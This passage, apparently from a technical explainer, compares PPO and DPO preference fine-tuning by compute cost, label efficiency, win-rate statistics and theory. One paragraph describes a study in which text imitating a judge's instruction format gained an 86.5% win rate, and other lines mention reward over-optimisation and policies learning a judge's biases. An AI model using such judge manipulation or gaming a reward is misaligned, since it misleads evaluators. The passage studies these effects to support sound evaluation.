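| *Tulu 3* | 28 hours on two nodes | 4 hours on one node | 14 times |
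| Ivison and colleagues | 3 days, plus 10 hours for the reward model | 9 hours | 9 to 18 times |
| *TUR-DPO* | 67 GPU-hours | 48 GPU-hours | 1.4 times |
| Raheja and Pochhi | 4 to 8 times SFT | 1.5 times SFT | 2.7 to 5.3 times |

The survey's figures imply a ratio of only 2.7 to 5.3 between PPO and DPO. The survey cites no measurement for these figures, and all three measured ratios fall outside that range.

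*Tulu 3* gives the clearest comparison. PPO used 56 node-hours and DPO used 4, a ratio of 14, not counting the time to train the reward model. A node is a server that typically holds eight GPUs. Ivison and colleagues trained on pods of 128 or 256 of Google's TPU chips, but they give the pod size only for PPO, which used 256. PPO therefore took about 9 times as much compute as DPO if DPO also used 256 chips, and about 18 times as much if DPO used 128.

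*TUR-DPO* reports the time to reach a 65% win rate instead of the length of a full run. That is a sensible comparison, but the figures are inconsistent and deserve little weight. The paper's carbon estimates for DPO and PPO imply twice the stated GPU-hours. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the 3.6 billion tokens reported for DPO would also take more computation than one of the paper's A100 GPUs could do in 48 hours, even at peak speed.

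Even with good measurements, the ratio would vary with how many answers PPO samples and how efficiently it generates them. Ivison and colleagues cut one PPO run from 60 hours to 12 by generating answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. This meant the policy had changed slightly before it trained on the later answers, and the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 on the same data, so the faster run lost most of PPO's advantage. However, the slower set-up scored 62.2 in the paper's main comparison, which suggests that a half-point difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

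The survey's figure for DPO is also an oversimplification. Counting passes gives 8 for a DPO pair and 3 for an SFT example, a ratio of about 2.7. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates 32.6 hours for DPO and 11.0 for SFT on one H100, a ratio of 3.0. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), DPO took 49 GPU-hours and SFT took 30 for Llama 2 7B, but DPO took slightly fewer than SFT for two smaller models.

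Timings for single runs exclude the compute used for tuning. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that DPO experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model took 255 H100-hours with the UltraFeedback dataset and 2,078 with the Dolci dataset, including evaluation. The final 8-billion-parameter DPO run in *Tulu 3* took 80 H100-hours. Tuning PPO takes more compute than tuning DPO because each run takes more, so the *Tulu 3* team did most of its preference experiments with DPO. PPO runs can also fail, as 2 of 10 did in *TUR-DPO*.

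Reinforcement learning for reasoning has since used far more compute than any of these runs. *Olmo 3* (2025) continued one such run on a 32-billion-parameter model for 21 days using 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

### Ways to cut the cost

**Adapters.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, known as adapters. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for it has two 4,096-by-16 matrices with 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% as many.

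Suppose the adapters for the 8-billion-parameter model have 40 million parameters, which take 0.64 GB of memory to train. DPO's total drops from 144 GB to about 17 GB, because one frozen copy of the model serves as the policy with the adapters on and as the reference policy with them off. PPO's total drops from 288 GB to about 49 GB if the policy, value model and reward model each have their own frozen copy, and to under 18 GB if all three share one copy and have separate adapters. LoRA saves much less time than memory, since every token still passes through the full network.

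**Stored reference probabilities.** DPO's reference policy and labelled answers stay fixed during training, so *Tulu 3* computed the reference log-probabilities once, beforehand, and stored them. In the example, this removes 16 GB and brings DPO's memory use down to SimPO's. *Tulu 3* also ran the preferred and rejected answers through the model separately, which reduced the memory for activations. Training losses stayed nearly the same with both changes. PPO cannot store its reference probabilities in advance because it generates its answers during training.

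**Smaller supporting models.** Of the supporting models, shrinking the value model saves the most memory because it is trained. *SPPO* (2026) pairs a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter value model. Using a value model of that size in the 8-billion-parameter example would save 104 GB and bring PPO down to 184 GB. Shrinking the frozen reward model to the same size would save only 13 GB.

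A larger reward model can still be worth using. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model needs 140 GB of memory when frozen, compared with 26 GB for the smaller one, and about 1,120 GB to train. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%, but the average score across all tests rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

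**Asynchronous generation.** In the simplest setup, generation and training alternate. Lambert points out that one very long answer can hold up a whole batch. Asynchronous systems generate on some GPUs while training on others, and copy the new weights to the generation GPUs every few steps. This requires an extra copy of the policy in memory (16 GB in the example), and the answers come from a slightly outdated version of the policy.

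A short delay seems to do little harm. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training with new weights sent every one to four steps, and *LlamaRL* (2025) found a negligible effect after correcting for the age of the samples. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a system that sends new weights after every update, even while answers are half-written, needed less computation than a more conventional asynchronous system to reach similar final performance.

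*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) reports a 1.61× speed-up over VERL, an open-source training framework, at comparable accuracy. Most of these experiments are on reasoning tasks. For preference fine-tuning, *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports training about 5 times as fast as asynchronous DPO, but it also changes the loss. It cites other work in which older samples lowered win rates.

Chen and colleagues regenerated answers only for the prompts with the lowest rewards and reused the rest. Regenerating 50–70% of the answers kept quality comparable, as judged by GPT-4, and made training 1.27 to 1.56 times as fast. This matches the speed-up expected from generating 30–50% fewer answers, since generation takes 71.8% of the training time. Choosing half of the answers at random made the model noticeably worse.

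### Trading computation for labels

Further DPO training on 10,000 pairs reuses the same 20,000 answers, whereas PPO can keep sampling new ones for the reward model to score. In *Tulu 3*, PPO sampled 300,000 answers. The scores add no new human judgement, but they extend the existing judgements to answers the current policy generates.

*REBEL* (2024) reports that, on a summarisation task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 53.7% with DPO, 63.1% with an iterative version of DPO and 67.4% with PPO. Like PPO, the iterative version trains on newly sampled answers, so most of PPO's gain over plain DPO probably comes from sampling and not from anything particular to PPO. Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller gain. Across five datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average when both used the same labelled pairs. Neither team measured how many more labels DPO would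 have needed to match PPO, which a developer would want to know when choosing between them.

Extra computation helps only to the extent that the reward model can reliably score the new answers. Ivison and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62% using a 70-billion-parameter reward model and unlabelled prompts from GSM8K's training set. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts. Adding mathematics and code prompts to the general set slightly lowered the overall average with all four reward models tested. Going through the prompts more than once did not help either, and sometimes made training collapse.

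### The bill for a small project

A team that tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 human comparisons, again priced at $1 to $10 each, would pay $10,000 to $100,000 for the comparisons. The training times in *Tulu 3* give a rough estimate of the GPU cost, assuming eight H100s per node and the $2 per GPU-hour that *Olmo 3* uses. At the $2.69 that *olmOCR* (2025) assumes, the GPU cost would be about a third higher.

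| Item | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One DPO run | 32 | $64 |
| One PPO run | 448 | $896 |
| Twenty DPO runs | 640 | $1,280 |
| Twenty PPO runs | 8,960 | $17,920 |
| 10,000 human labels | | $10,000 to $100,000 |

A single PPO run costs $832 more than a single DPO run. PPO makes up the difference if it needs 832 fewer labels at $1 each, about 8% of the dataset, or 83 fewer at $10 each. These figures exclude the cost of training the reward model and, more importantly, the engineers' time, which could easily cost more than the GPUs.

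If the team tunes each method by trying twenty settings, PPO costs $16,640 more, which exceeds the whole labelling budget at $1 per label. At $10 per label, PPO would have to save 1,664 labels, or 17%, to cover the extra cost. A team that can use AI labels at less than a cent each has little reason to use PPO to save labels, since the extra $832 for one run would buy more than 83,000 of them.

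## What win rates can and cannot show

Whether PPO justifies its extra computation often depends on a difference of a few points in a test score. Some of these differences reflect better training, while others come from the choice of test prompts, a lucky training run, the judge's preferences or extra tuning.

### Ways of scoring a model

The most direct test is to show people an answer from the new model beside one from a fixed opponent and count how often they prefer the new model's. A tie usually counts as half a win. The win rate depends heavily on the opponent, since 60% against GPT-4 is much harder to reach than 60% against the SFT model. Human judgements of test answers cost about as much as training labels, so most papers use a language model as the judge.

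AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and its judge compares each answer with one from a fixed version of GPT-4. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts. According to *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), its judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, because a judge's verdict may change with the order, one of several biases that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews. A Bradley-Terry fit then combines the 1,000 judgements into a score.

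Scoring with a learned reward model takes even less work, because it rates each answer without comparing it to another. But if the same reward model was used to train the policy, a rising score may just reflect over-optimisation. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also reports that existing reward models do poorly on tasks unlike their training data.

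Researchers can also measure accuracy on held-out preference pairs, the share of unseen pairs where the model scores the preferred answer higher. This tests whether a model can rank existing answers, not whether it can write good ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) used SimPO to train models on different subsets of one dataset. The model trained on a subset of unstable pairs reached 61.8% accuracy, and the model trained on a random subset of the same size reached 61.0%, a difference well within the error for 2,000 test pairs. But on AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on unstable pairs scored 9.8 and the model trained on random pairs scored 12.8.

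### Error from the choice of prompts

A different set of prompts would give a slightly different win rate. If p is the win rate as a fraction and n is the number of independent prompts, the standard error is:

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

A win rate of 91% on 500 prompts has a standard error of √(0.91 × 0.09 / 500) = 0.0128, or about 1.3 points. The difference between two independent results like this has a standard error √2 times as large, about 1.8 points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a gap must be about twice its standard error, or 3.5 points here. Uncertainty is greatest near 50%, where the gap would have to be about 6 points. Using several judges per answer makes each verdict more reliable but does not increase the number of prompts.

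When two models are tested on the same prompts, their results are not independent, and a paired analysis can estimate the gap between them more precisely. Suppose model A wins on 455 of 500 prompts and model B on 445. They both lose on 35 prompts, only B loses on 20, and only A loses on 10. Treating the results as independent gives the 2-point gap a standard error of 1.9 points. A paired analysis, which uses the 30 prompts where the outcomes differ, gives 1.1 points. Readers can't do this calculation if a paper reports only the two win rates, because it also requires the number of prompts where the outcomes differ.

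AlpacaEval reports its own standard errors, which *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reproduces for eight methods on two models. They range from 0.4 to 1.8 points, and most match the formula closely. But for MixDPO, the method with the highest win rate, the reported error is 0.9 points at a win rate of 36.7%, where the formula gives 1.7.

### Variation between training runs

These error bars apply to a single trained model. Training again with a new random seed typically changes the order of the data and any randomly initialised weights, which produces a different model with a different score.

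Several 2026 papers measured this spread. Cho and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) retrained two sizes of Qwen model with DPO. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) repeated its DPO runs with three seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) repeated an SFT run that taught a model to reason in Greek.

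| Source | Method | Test | Results by seed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 30.44, 30.88, 33.01 | 1.4 |
| Li | DPO, 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | three runs, average 49.08 | 0.6 |
| Li | DPO, 3 billion parameters | GSM8K | 16.45, 12.43 | 2.8 |
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO | two benchmarks | three runs each | 0.3 to 0.5 |
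| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT | Greek reasoning | 76.2, 68.7, 76.4 | 4.4 |

Li gives a standard deviation of 2.0 for the 3-billion-parameter model, but the usual sample formula gives 2.8. Two or three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and only the SimPO row is for a win rate. The spread clearly varies a lot between set-ups, so it isn't safe to take a small value from one paper and use it in another.

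SimPO's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of prompts and 1.4 from the choice of seed. The combined standard error is 2.1 points for one run and 3.0 for the difference between two runs. A gap between two single runs would need to be about 6 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from noise, unless a paired analysis reduces the error from the prompts.

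Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs each method needs to have a 90% chance of detecting a real gap:

runs per method ≈ 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × standard deviation / gap )²

With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 6.3-point gap in win rate takes about 11 runs per method, and detecting a 3.2-point gap takes about 40. With SimPO's standard deviation of 1.4 points, a 3-point gap takes 5 runs per method and a 1-point gap about 40. Few papers train any method that many times.

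A result can still be convincing with fewer runs if it is consistent. Cho and colleagues compared SimPO with their own method, GAPO, which gives less weight to preference pairs that are sensitive to small changes in the model. GAPO won with all three new seeds, by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 3.6 points for the seed used during development. Both methods scored higher with the development seed than they averaged over the new ones. Choosing a method while looking at one seed's results may have inflated both scores, but most of the gap remained with the new seeds.

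Repeating a run with different seeds is informative only if the seed changes the training. In Li's first experiments, DPO scored 51.18% with all three seeds because a software default kept the data in the same order. After Li fixed the fault, the average fell to 49.08%. The "five random seeds" in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) appear to vary only how the finished models sample their answers, so they would not capture differences between training runs.

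### Length and style

Both people and language models tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer can raise a model's raw win rate by making it more verbose. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length. It then estimates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98. A high correlation across a whole leaderboard does not guarantee that the test can distinguish two similar versions of one model.

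Correcting for length can change which method looks better. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, a DPO variant called SelectiveDPO had a raw win rate of 30.4% on a Llama model, compared with 16.8% for DPO. With length control, SelectiveDPO scored 8.9% and DPO 9.4%. The correction does not remove every effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length.

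Judges can fail much more badly under deliberate attack. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave the same uninformative text as the answer to every prompt and got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. They designed the text to confuse the judge by imitating the format of its instructions. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such text, but the result shows that a high win rate doesn't prove the answers are useful.

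Style is a more common problem. Feuer and colleagues altered a strong model's answers and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, shortening the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The changes differed in size, since sarcasm affected the whole answer and the false fact only part of it. Even so, a judge that penalizes a false central claim so little is a poor test of accuracy.

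The same team tested whether higher scores from a judge carry over to questions with known answers. They took 8-billion-parameter Llama models fine-tuned on three different SFT datasets and compared each before and after DPO. The table shows how many points each score changed.

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
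| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

World knowledge fell every time. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model became much safer. The new answers may have been clearer or more complete, but the judge's preference for them did not show that the models had become more accurate.

Giving the judge better instructions does not reliably correct its biases. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their safety verdicts when the definition of safety differed from their prior views. Adding a second judge can help, because different judges have different biases. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of the four judges had a length bias, but the Skywork judge did not. The paper warns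 that overall agreement with people can hide such biases.

### When the same model labels and grades

The judge's biases matter more if it also labelled the training data. Suppose people like answers with and without bullet points equally, but a judge picks the answer with bullet points 70% of the time. A policy trained on that judge's labels learns to use bullet points. It would win 70% of the time against an opponent that never uses them if the same judge compared the answers, but 50% of the time if people did. A method that learned the bias from fewer labels would look more sample-efficient, though people would see no benefit.

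In many public results, the model that labelled the training data may share preferences with the judge. UltraFeedback, a popular training dataset, uses ratings from GPT-4, and a version of GPT-4 is also the standard judge for Arena-Hard. Feuer and colleagues used UltraFeedback for all their DPO runs, so part of the Arena-Hard gains may reflect these shared preferences.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, also trained on UltraFeedback but used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Chen, Liu and colleagues used Llama models to choose the training pairs and a Mixtral model to score the results. Using a different judge removes biases specific to the labeller, but not those that many models share, such as a preference for longer answers. To measure the inflation in win rates directly, researchers would have to score the same policies with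 the labelling model, an unrelated judge and people.

Experiments that simulate annotators with a model can show how quickly a method learns that model's preferences, but not whether people would prefer the result.

### Unequal tuning

A new method can also win because its developers tuned it more carefully than its rivals. Viano and colleagues' ML-RDPO trains on the usual preference labels and on ratings of how much better one answer is than the other. The setting V controls how heavily the ratings count. The trained model's AlpacaEval win rate was 2.4% with V at 1 and 23.5% with V at 1/100, compared with 15.1% for the SFT model it started from. The opponent was probably GPT-4, as in the paper's main tests. The table's caption names the SFT model, but that model would score about 50% against itself.

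The team tried five values of this kind for each of two new methods and kept the one with the highest AlpacaEval score, but left DPO at its standard settings. If five settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1.4 points, the highest score would be about 1.6 points too high on average. The team then used the chosen values on two other models, which is a fairer test, though the prompts were the same.

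*LSC-DPO* (2026) shows how much a win-rate comparison can depend on the baseline's settings. DPO's length-controlled win rate was 19.2% with β at 0.01, 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8. The paper's own variant scored 22.7% at 0.01 and 19.1% at 0.1. Its lead over DPO was therefore 3.5 points at 0.01, the best β for both methods, and 10.4 points at 0.1, the default in the original DPO work. Being less sensitive to β is useful, but it is a different advantage from a higher best score.

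Tuning can change the ranking of methods as well as the size of the gaps between them. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested ten algorithms that learn from fixed datasets in robotics, navigation and games. With published settings, BCQ did better than IQL across 49 datasets, but after tuning, IQL did better. The study did not test language models, but papers on preference fine-tuning have the same problem and much smaller tuning budgets.

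### A checklist for claimed advantages

1. Did the methods start from the same model, with the same labels and the same unlabelled prompts?
2. Who were the opponent and the judge? Win rates against different opponents are not comparable.
3. Is the gap at least twice its standard error? For independent results on 500 prompts, that means about 6 points near 50% and 3.5 points near 91%.
4. How many times did the researchers train each method, and did the scores vary between seeds?
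5. Does the advantage remain after length control?
6. Did the judge, or a closely related model, also label the training data?
7. Did every method get a similar tuning budget, and did the researchers choose settings without using the test prompts?
8. Does the gain also appear with human raters, or on tests with answers that software can check?

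## How many comparisons are needed in theory

Researchers can use statistical theory to compare the methods without judges, random seeds or tuning budgets. They assume that a true reward exists, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training finds the minimum of each loss. They then work out how close each method gets to the true reward or the best policy with n labels. The results are exact for simple mathematical models but only a rough guide to large networks.

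### Information in one label

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat each label as the toss of a weighted coin, where p is the Bradley-Terry probability that answer A wins. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an observation determines an unknown quantity, follows from this. For the reward difference between A and B, it is:

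information per label = p × (1 − p)

standard error from n labels ≈ 1 / √( n × p × (1 − p) )

| True reward difference | Chance that the better answer wins | Information per label | Standard error from 100 labels | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 | 553 |

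Pairs in which labellers almost always prefer the same answer give little information about the size of the difference, because the estimate depends on the few labels that favour the other answer. With a true difference of 3, about 5 of 100 labels should favour the worse answer. If 3 do, the estimated difference is log(97/3) = 3.5, and if 7 do, it is log(93/7) = 2.6.

If the goal is instead to find out which answer is better, lopsided pairs are the easy ones. A single label is right 95% of the time if the difference is 3, but only 55% of the time if it is 0.2. Showing that a difference of 0.2 is real requires a standard error of about 0.1, which takes about 400 labels. That would rarely be worth the money, since the two answers are almost equally good.

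A binary label carries at most one bit, so 10,000 labels carry at most 10,000 bits, far too little to set billions of weights from scratch. Preference training can work with so few labels because pre-training has already given the model useful features, and the labels are only needed to learn how those features relate to quality.

### Sharing labels across pairs

Nobody collects 100 labels on every pair, so a reward model has to combine evidence from different pairs. Zhu and colleagues study the simplest way of doing this, a linear reward:

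r(x, y) = θ_1 × φ_1(x, y) + … + θ_d × φ_d(x, y)

The d features φ are fixed, and training only has to find the weights θ. In a language model, the features would be the numbers in the last hidden layer, so this amounts to training a reward model's final layer and freezing the rest. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, fitting the Bradley-Terry loss gives:

error ≤ C × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

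Here C is a constant, and the error is the root-mean-square mistake in the predicted reward differences over the labelled pairs. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. Doubling the number of features, d, doubles the labels needed for the same error, at least when d is much larger than the log term.

For nearly even pairs, the error with d unknowns and n labels is about 2√(d/n) under the usual large-sample approximation, which agrees with the table's 0.20 for one unknown and 100 labels. With 4,096 features, the width of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the same precision would require about 410,000 labels. None of the human datasets in the earlier table is that large.

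Reward models trained on far fewer labels are still useful, so the real problem must be easier than this calculation suggests. Ranking two answers correctly takes less precision than measuring the gap between them. There may also be only a few features that matter.

The choice of loss affects how much a developer gets from each label. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, converges on the true reward, but that fitting whole rankings with the Plackett-Luce model estimates it with lower variance when there are many labels. A developer who already has rankings could therefore get a better reward model from them without paying for more labels.

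A small average error on the labelled pairs does not guarantee a good policy. If an answer appears in only one pair and wins by luck, the fit gives it the highest score the model allows, and a policy that always picks the top-scoring answer will pick it. Zhu and colleagues show that, for any number of labels, there is a problem in which such a policy's expected reward is at least 0.1 below that of the best policy. With a pessimistic version, which lowers the scores of answers that the data barely cover, the shortfall shrinks in line with √(d/n), provided that coverage is good enough. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference policy can provide some of this pessimism.

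### Comparing the bounds for RLHF and DPO

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, apply the same kind of analysis to both methods. Their reward model is linear with d_R features. Their policy is log-linear, which means that the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of d_P features plus a constant for each prompt. Leaving out constants and log factors, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward is:

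two-stage RLHF: √(d_R / n) + β × K

DPO: d_P / (β × n) + β × K

K is the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy, so β × K is the part of DPO's shortfall that comes from staying close to the reference. Lowering β reduces this part but increases the other term. Nika and colleagues set β to √(d_P/n), so DPO's shortfall shrinks in line with √(d_P/n). The comparison then depends mainly on the number of features. If the policy needs four times as many features as the reward model, DPO needs roughly four times as many labels.

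If the two numbers are equal, the bounds give little reason to prefer either method. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both methods estimate the same weights and need the same number of labels when a linear reward model and a log-linear policy share the same features and the policy picks a whole answer in one step. In that case, the bounds probably differ in form, 1/√n versus 1/n, because of how they were proved.

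### When a model cannot represent the right answer

Shi and colleagues first compare the methods with unlimited labels, then with scarce ones. They measure each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited labels, the differences between the methods depend on misspecification.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent the best policy** | Both methods find the best policy | DPO is equal or better |
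| **Policy model cannot** | Two-stage RLHF is equal or better | Either can be better |

One of their examples has three possible answers. A and B each have a true reward of 12, and C has a true reward of 0. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, and β is 1. The policy's features for C are the average of those for A and B, so making A more likely relative to C makes B less likely relative to C by the same factor.

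In the labels, A and B nearly always beat C, and each beats the other half the time. Moving the policy towards A improves the fit on A against C, but it worsens the fit on B against C by more and no longer matches the even split between A and B. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy does not move, so the trained model still gives C, the bad answer, a third of the time.

RLHF learns the rewards 12, 12 and 0, then looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus the penalty. The policy can give up B without lowering its average reward, because A is just as good. Shi and colleagues limit how far the policy can separate A from B, and at that limit it produces A about 87% of the time, C about 12% and B less than 2%. DPO on freshly sampled pairs does not avoid the problem here, even with a sampling scheme meant to bring its updates close to those of reinforcement learning.

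The outcome reverses if the restriction applies to the reward model instead of the policy. A reward model that must score C halfway between A and B fits the labels best by giving all three the same score. RLHF then has no reward differences to optimise, so it returns the reference policy. DPO, with an unrestricted policy, learns to give C almost no probability.

If the reward model and the policy are both too limited, but the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as DPO's implicit reward, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. If one can represent more rewards than the other, either method can do better, and Shi and colleagues construct examples of both outcomes. A richer reward model does not always help RLHF, because a limited policy may be unable to make good use of it. In every case, each method finds the best available policy for the reward it has learned, so the comparison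 depends on which learned reward leads to the better policy.

### Why a policy may be harder to learn

For language models, Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the more limited of the two. A reward model scores finished answers, but a policy has to choose every token, and the best choice depends on what is likely to come next. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by e^(q/β) and rescales, where q is the value of choosing that token:

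q = β × log( average of e^(reward/β) over the reference policy's continuations )

Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. If half of the reference policy's continuations after an opening are correct, the opening's q is 0.93. If only 1% are correct, q is 0.54. The true reward is the same in both cases, but a policy trained with DPO has to fit these q values, which depend on both what people like and how the reference policy tends to write.

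To show that this can cost labels, Shi and colleagues construct a task in which an answer has just two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can therefore ignore most of the features. The policy cannot, because the value of the first token also includes the expected value of the second, and the task is set up so that this depends on all d features. Leaving out constants, the mean squared error in the predicted reward differences is:

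DPO: at least d / n

reward model: at most k × log(d) / n

With 4,096 features, of which 5%, or about 205, are relevant, k × log(d) is about 1,700, and DPO's error is about 4,096 / 1,700 = 2.4 times the reward model's. The reward model's advantage is well short of twentyfold, even though only one feature in 20 is relevant, because the relevant features still have to be identified, which accounts for the factor log(4,096) = 8.3. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that found 4.2% to 7.5% of features relevant in a reward model, which would put the ratio between 2.9 and 1.6. Above 12%, it would drop below 1. The omitted constants could easily change a ratio this small.

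The proof also relies on an estimator that nobody uses to train reward models. It tries every set of k features and keeps the one that fits best, and there are more than 10^350 ways to choose 205 features out of 4,096. A practical alternative penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, but its guarantee is only √(k × log(d) / n). Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. It is a plain fit, for which the known guarantee is d/n, the same as for DPO. This shrinks faster than the penalized estimator's guarantee and, with these numbers, is better beyond about 10,000 labels.

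DPO's lower bound applies only if n is at least of order d², which is about 17 million labels here. The theorem also covers the quality of the final policy, but DPO's lower bound on lost quality shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while RLHF's upper bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The two bounds cross at about 40 million labels, so the theorem guarantees RLHF the better policy in at most a narrow range, between about 17 and 40 million labels, which is far more than any human dataset contains.

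In this very specific task, each answer in the training data repeats one token, so annotators compare "aa" with "bb". Both methods already know the correct weights for the second token, and Shi and colleagues chose the features to make the policy's problem dense. They note that the theorems do not directly extend to three or more tokens, though they expect the underlying difficulty to remain. The result is best read as proof that DPO can need more labels than reward learning, and it does not imply that DPO needs 2.4 times as many in practice.

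### A test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment at label budgets that a small team could afford. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, on 5,000 example answers. They then trained one copy with DPO and another as an ordinary reward model, using 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which answer is better and which is safer.

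With both kinds of label, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. Each result used three seeds, and every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs. This comparison is more relevant to practice than the two-token theorem because the reward model was trained without a special estimator.

However, the experiment compared two ways of scoring answers and did not measure which method would produce better answers from the same labels. The model is also tiny by current standards. The team trained DPO and the reward model with the same settings, including a learning rate of 0.0001, and did little tuning. DPO often needs a much lower learning rate than other kinds of training, so this rate may have put it at a disadvantage, although suitable rates vary with the model and the type of fine-tuning.

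### The puzzle of the extra step

A reward model summarises the labels, so it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than they do, and sampling new answers adds none. It is therefore unclear why two-stage training should ever beat training on the labels directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if training is exact, the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, and the policy can represent the solution. This result holds for any number of labels and any coverage.

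Swamy and colleagues' experiments gave a different result. They trained open Pythia models on about 93,000 human comparisons of forum-post summaries, and used the DPO loss throughout so that differences between PPO and DPO could not affect the outcome. Direct training used the human-labelled pairs. For two-stage training, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the SFT model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

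The experiment used three training seeds, and GPT-4o judged the results on 600 prompts. Two-stage training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. The choice of prompts could explain only about 6 points, so the gap is fairly convincing. The same reward model also improved a policy that had already completed DPO, with no new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
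|---|---|---|
| DPO is worse at staying near the reference policy | Use the same loss and penalty weight for both approaches | The gap remained |
| Extra machine-labelled samples make the search for a good policy easier | Nearly triple the training set with more prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of labelled answers from many sources | Train everything on the SFT model's own answers, labelled by GPT-4o | The reward model still improved the DPO policy |
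| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Compare them with implicit rewards on held-out pairs and on new samples | They were better on both, so unfamiliarity was not the root cause |

Their explanation is that judging is easier to learn than generating. For example, people may prefer summaries that state the main problem, mention the outcome and leave out trivia. A reward model can learn this fairly simple rule from the labels, while a policy has to learn which token comes next in every half-written summary. Two-stage training uses the labels to find the rule, then uses computation to find a policy that follows it. DPO has to search through all the policies the network can represent, including many that are not best under any simple rule.

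A reward model and a policy of the same size can represent equally complicated functions, so this explanation needs another assumption. Swamy and colleagues suggest that large networks tend to learn simple functions when those fit the data, so a simple reward can be learned from fewer labels even in a large network. To support this, they used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. Models much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as models of the same size, and larger ones did no better.

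### Removing the gap between judging and generating

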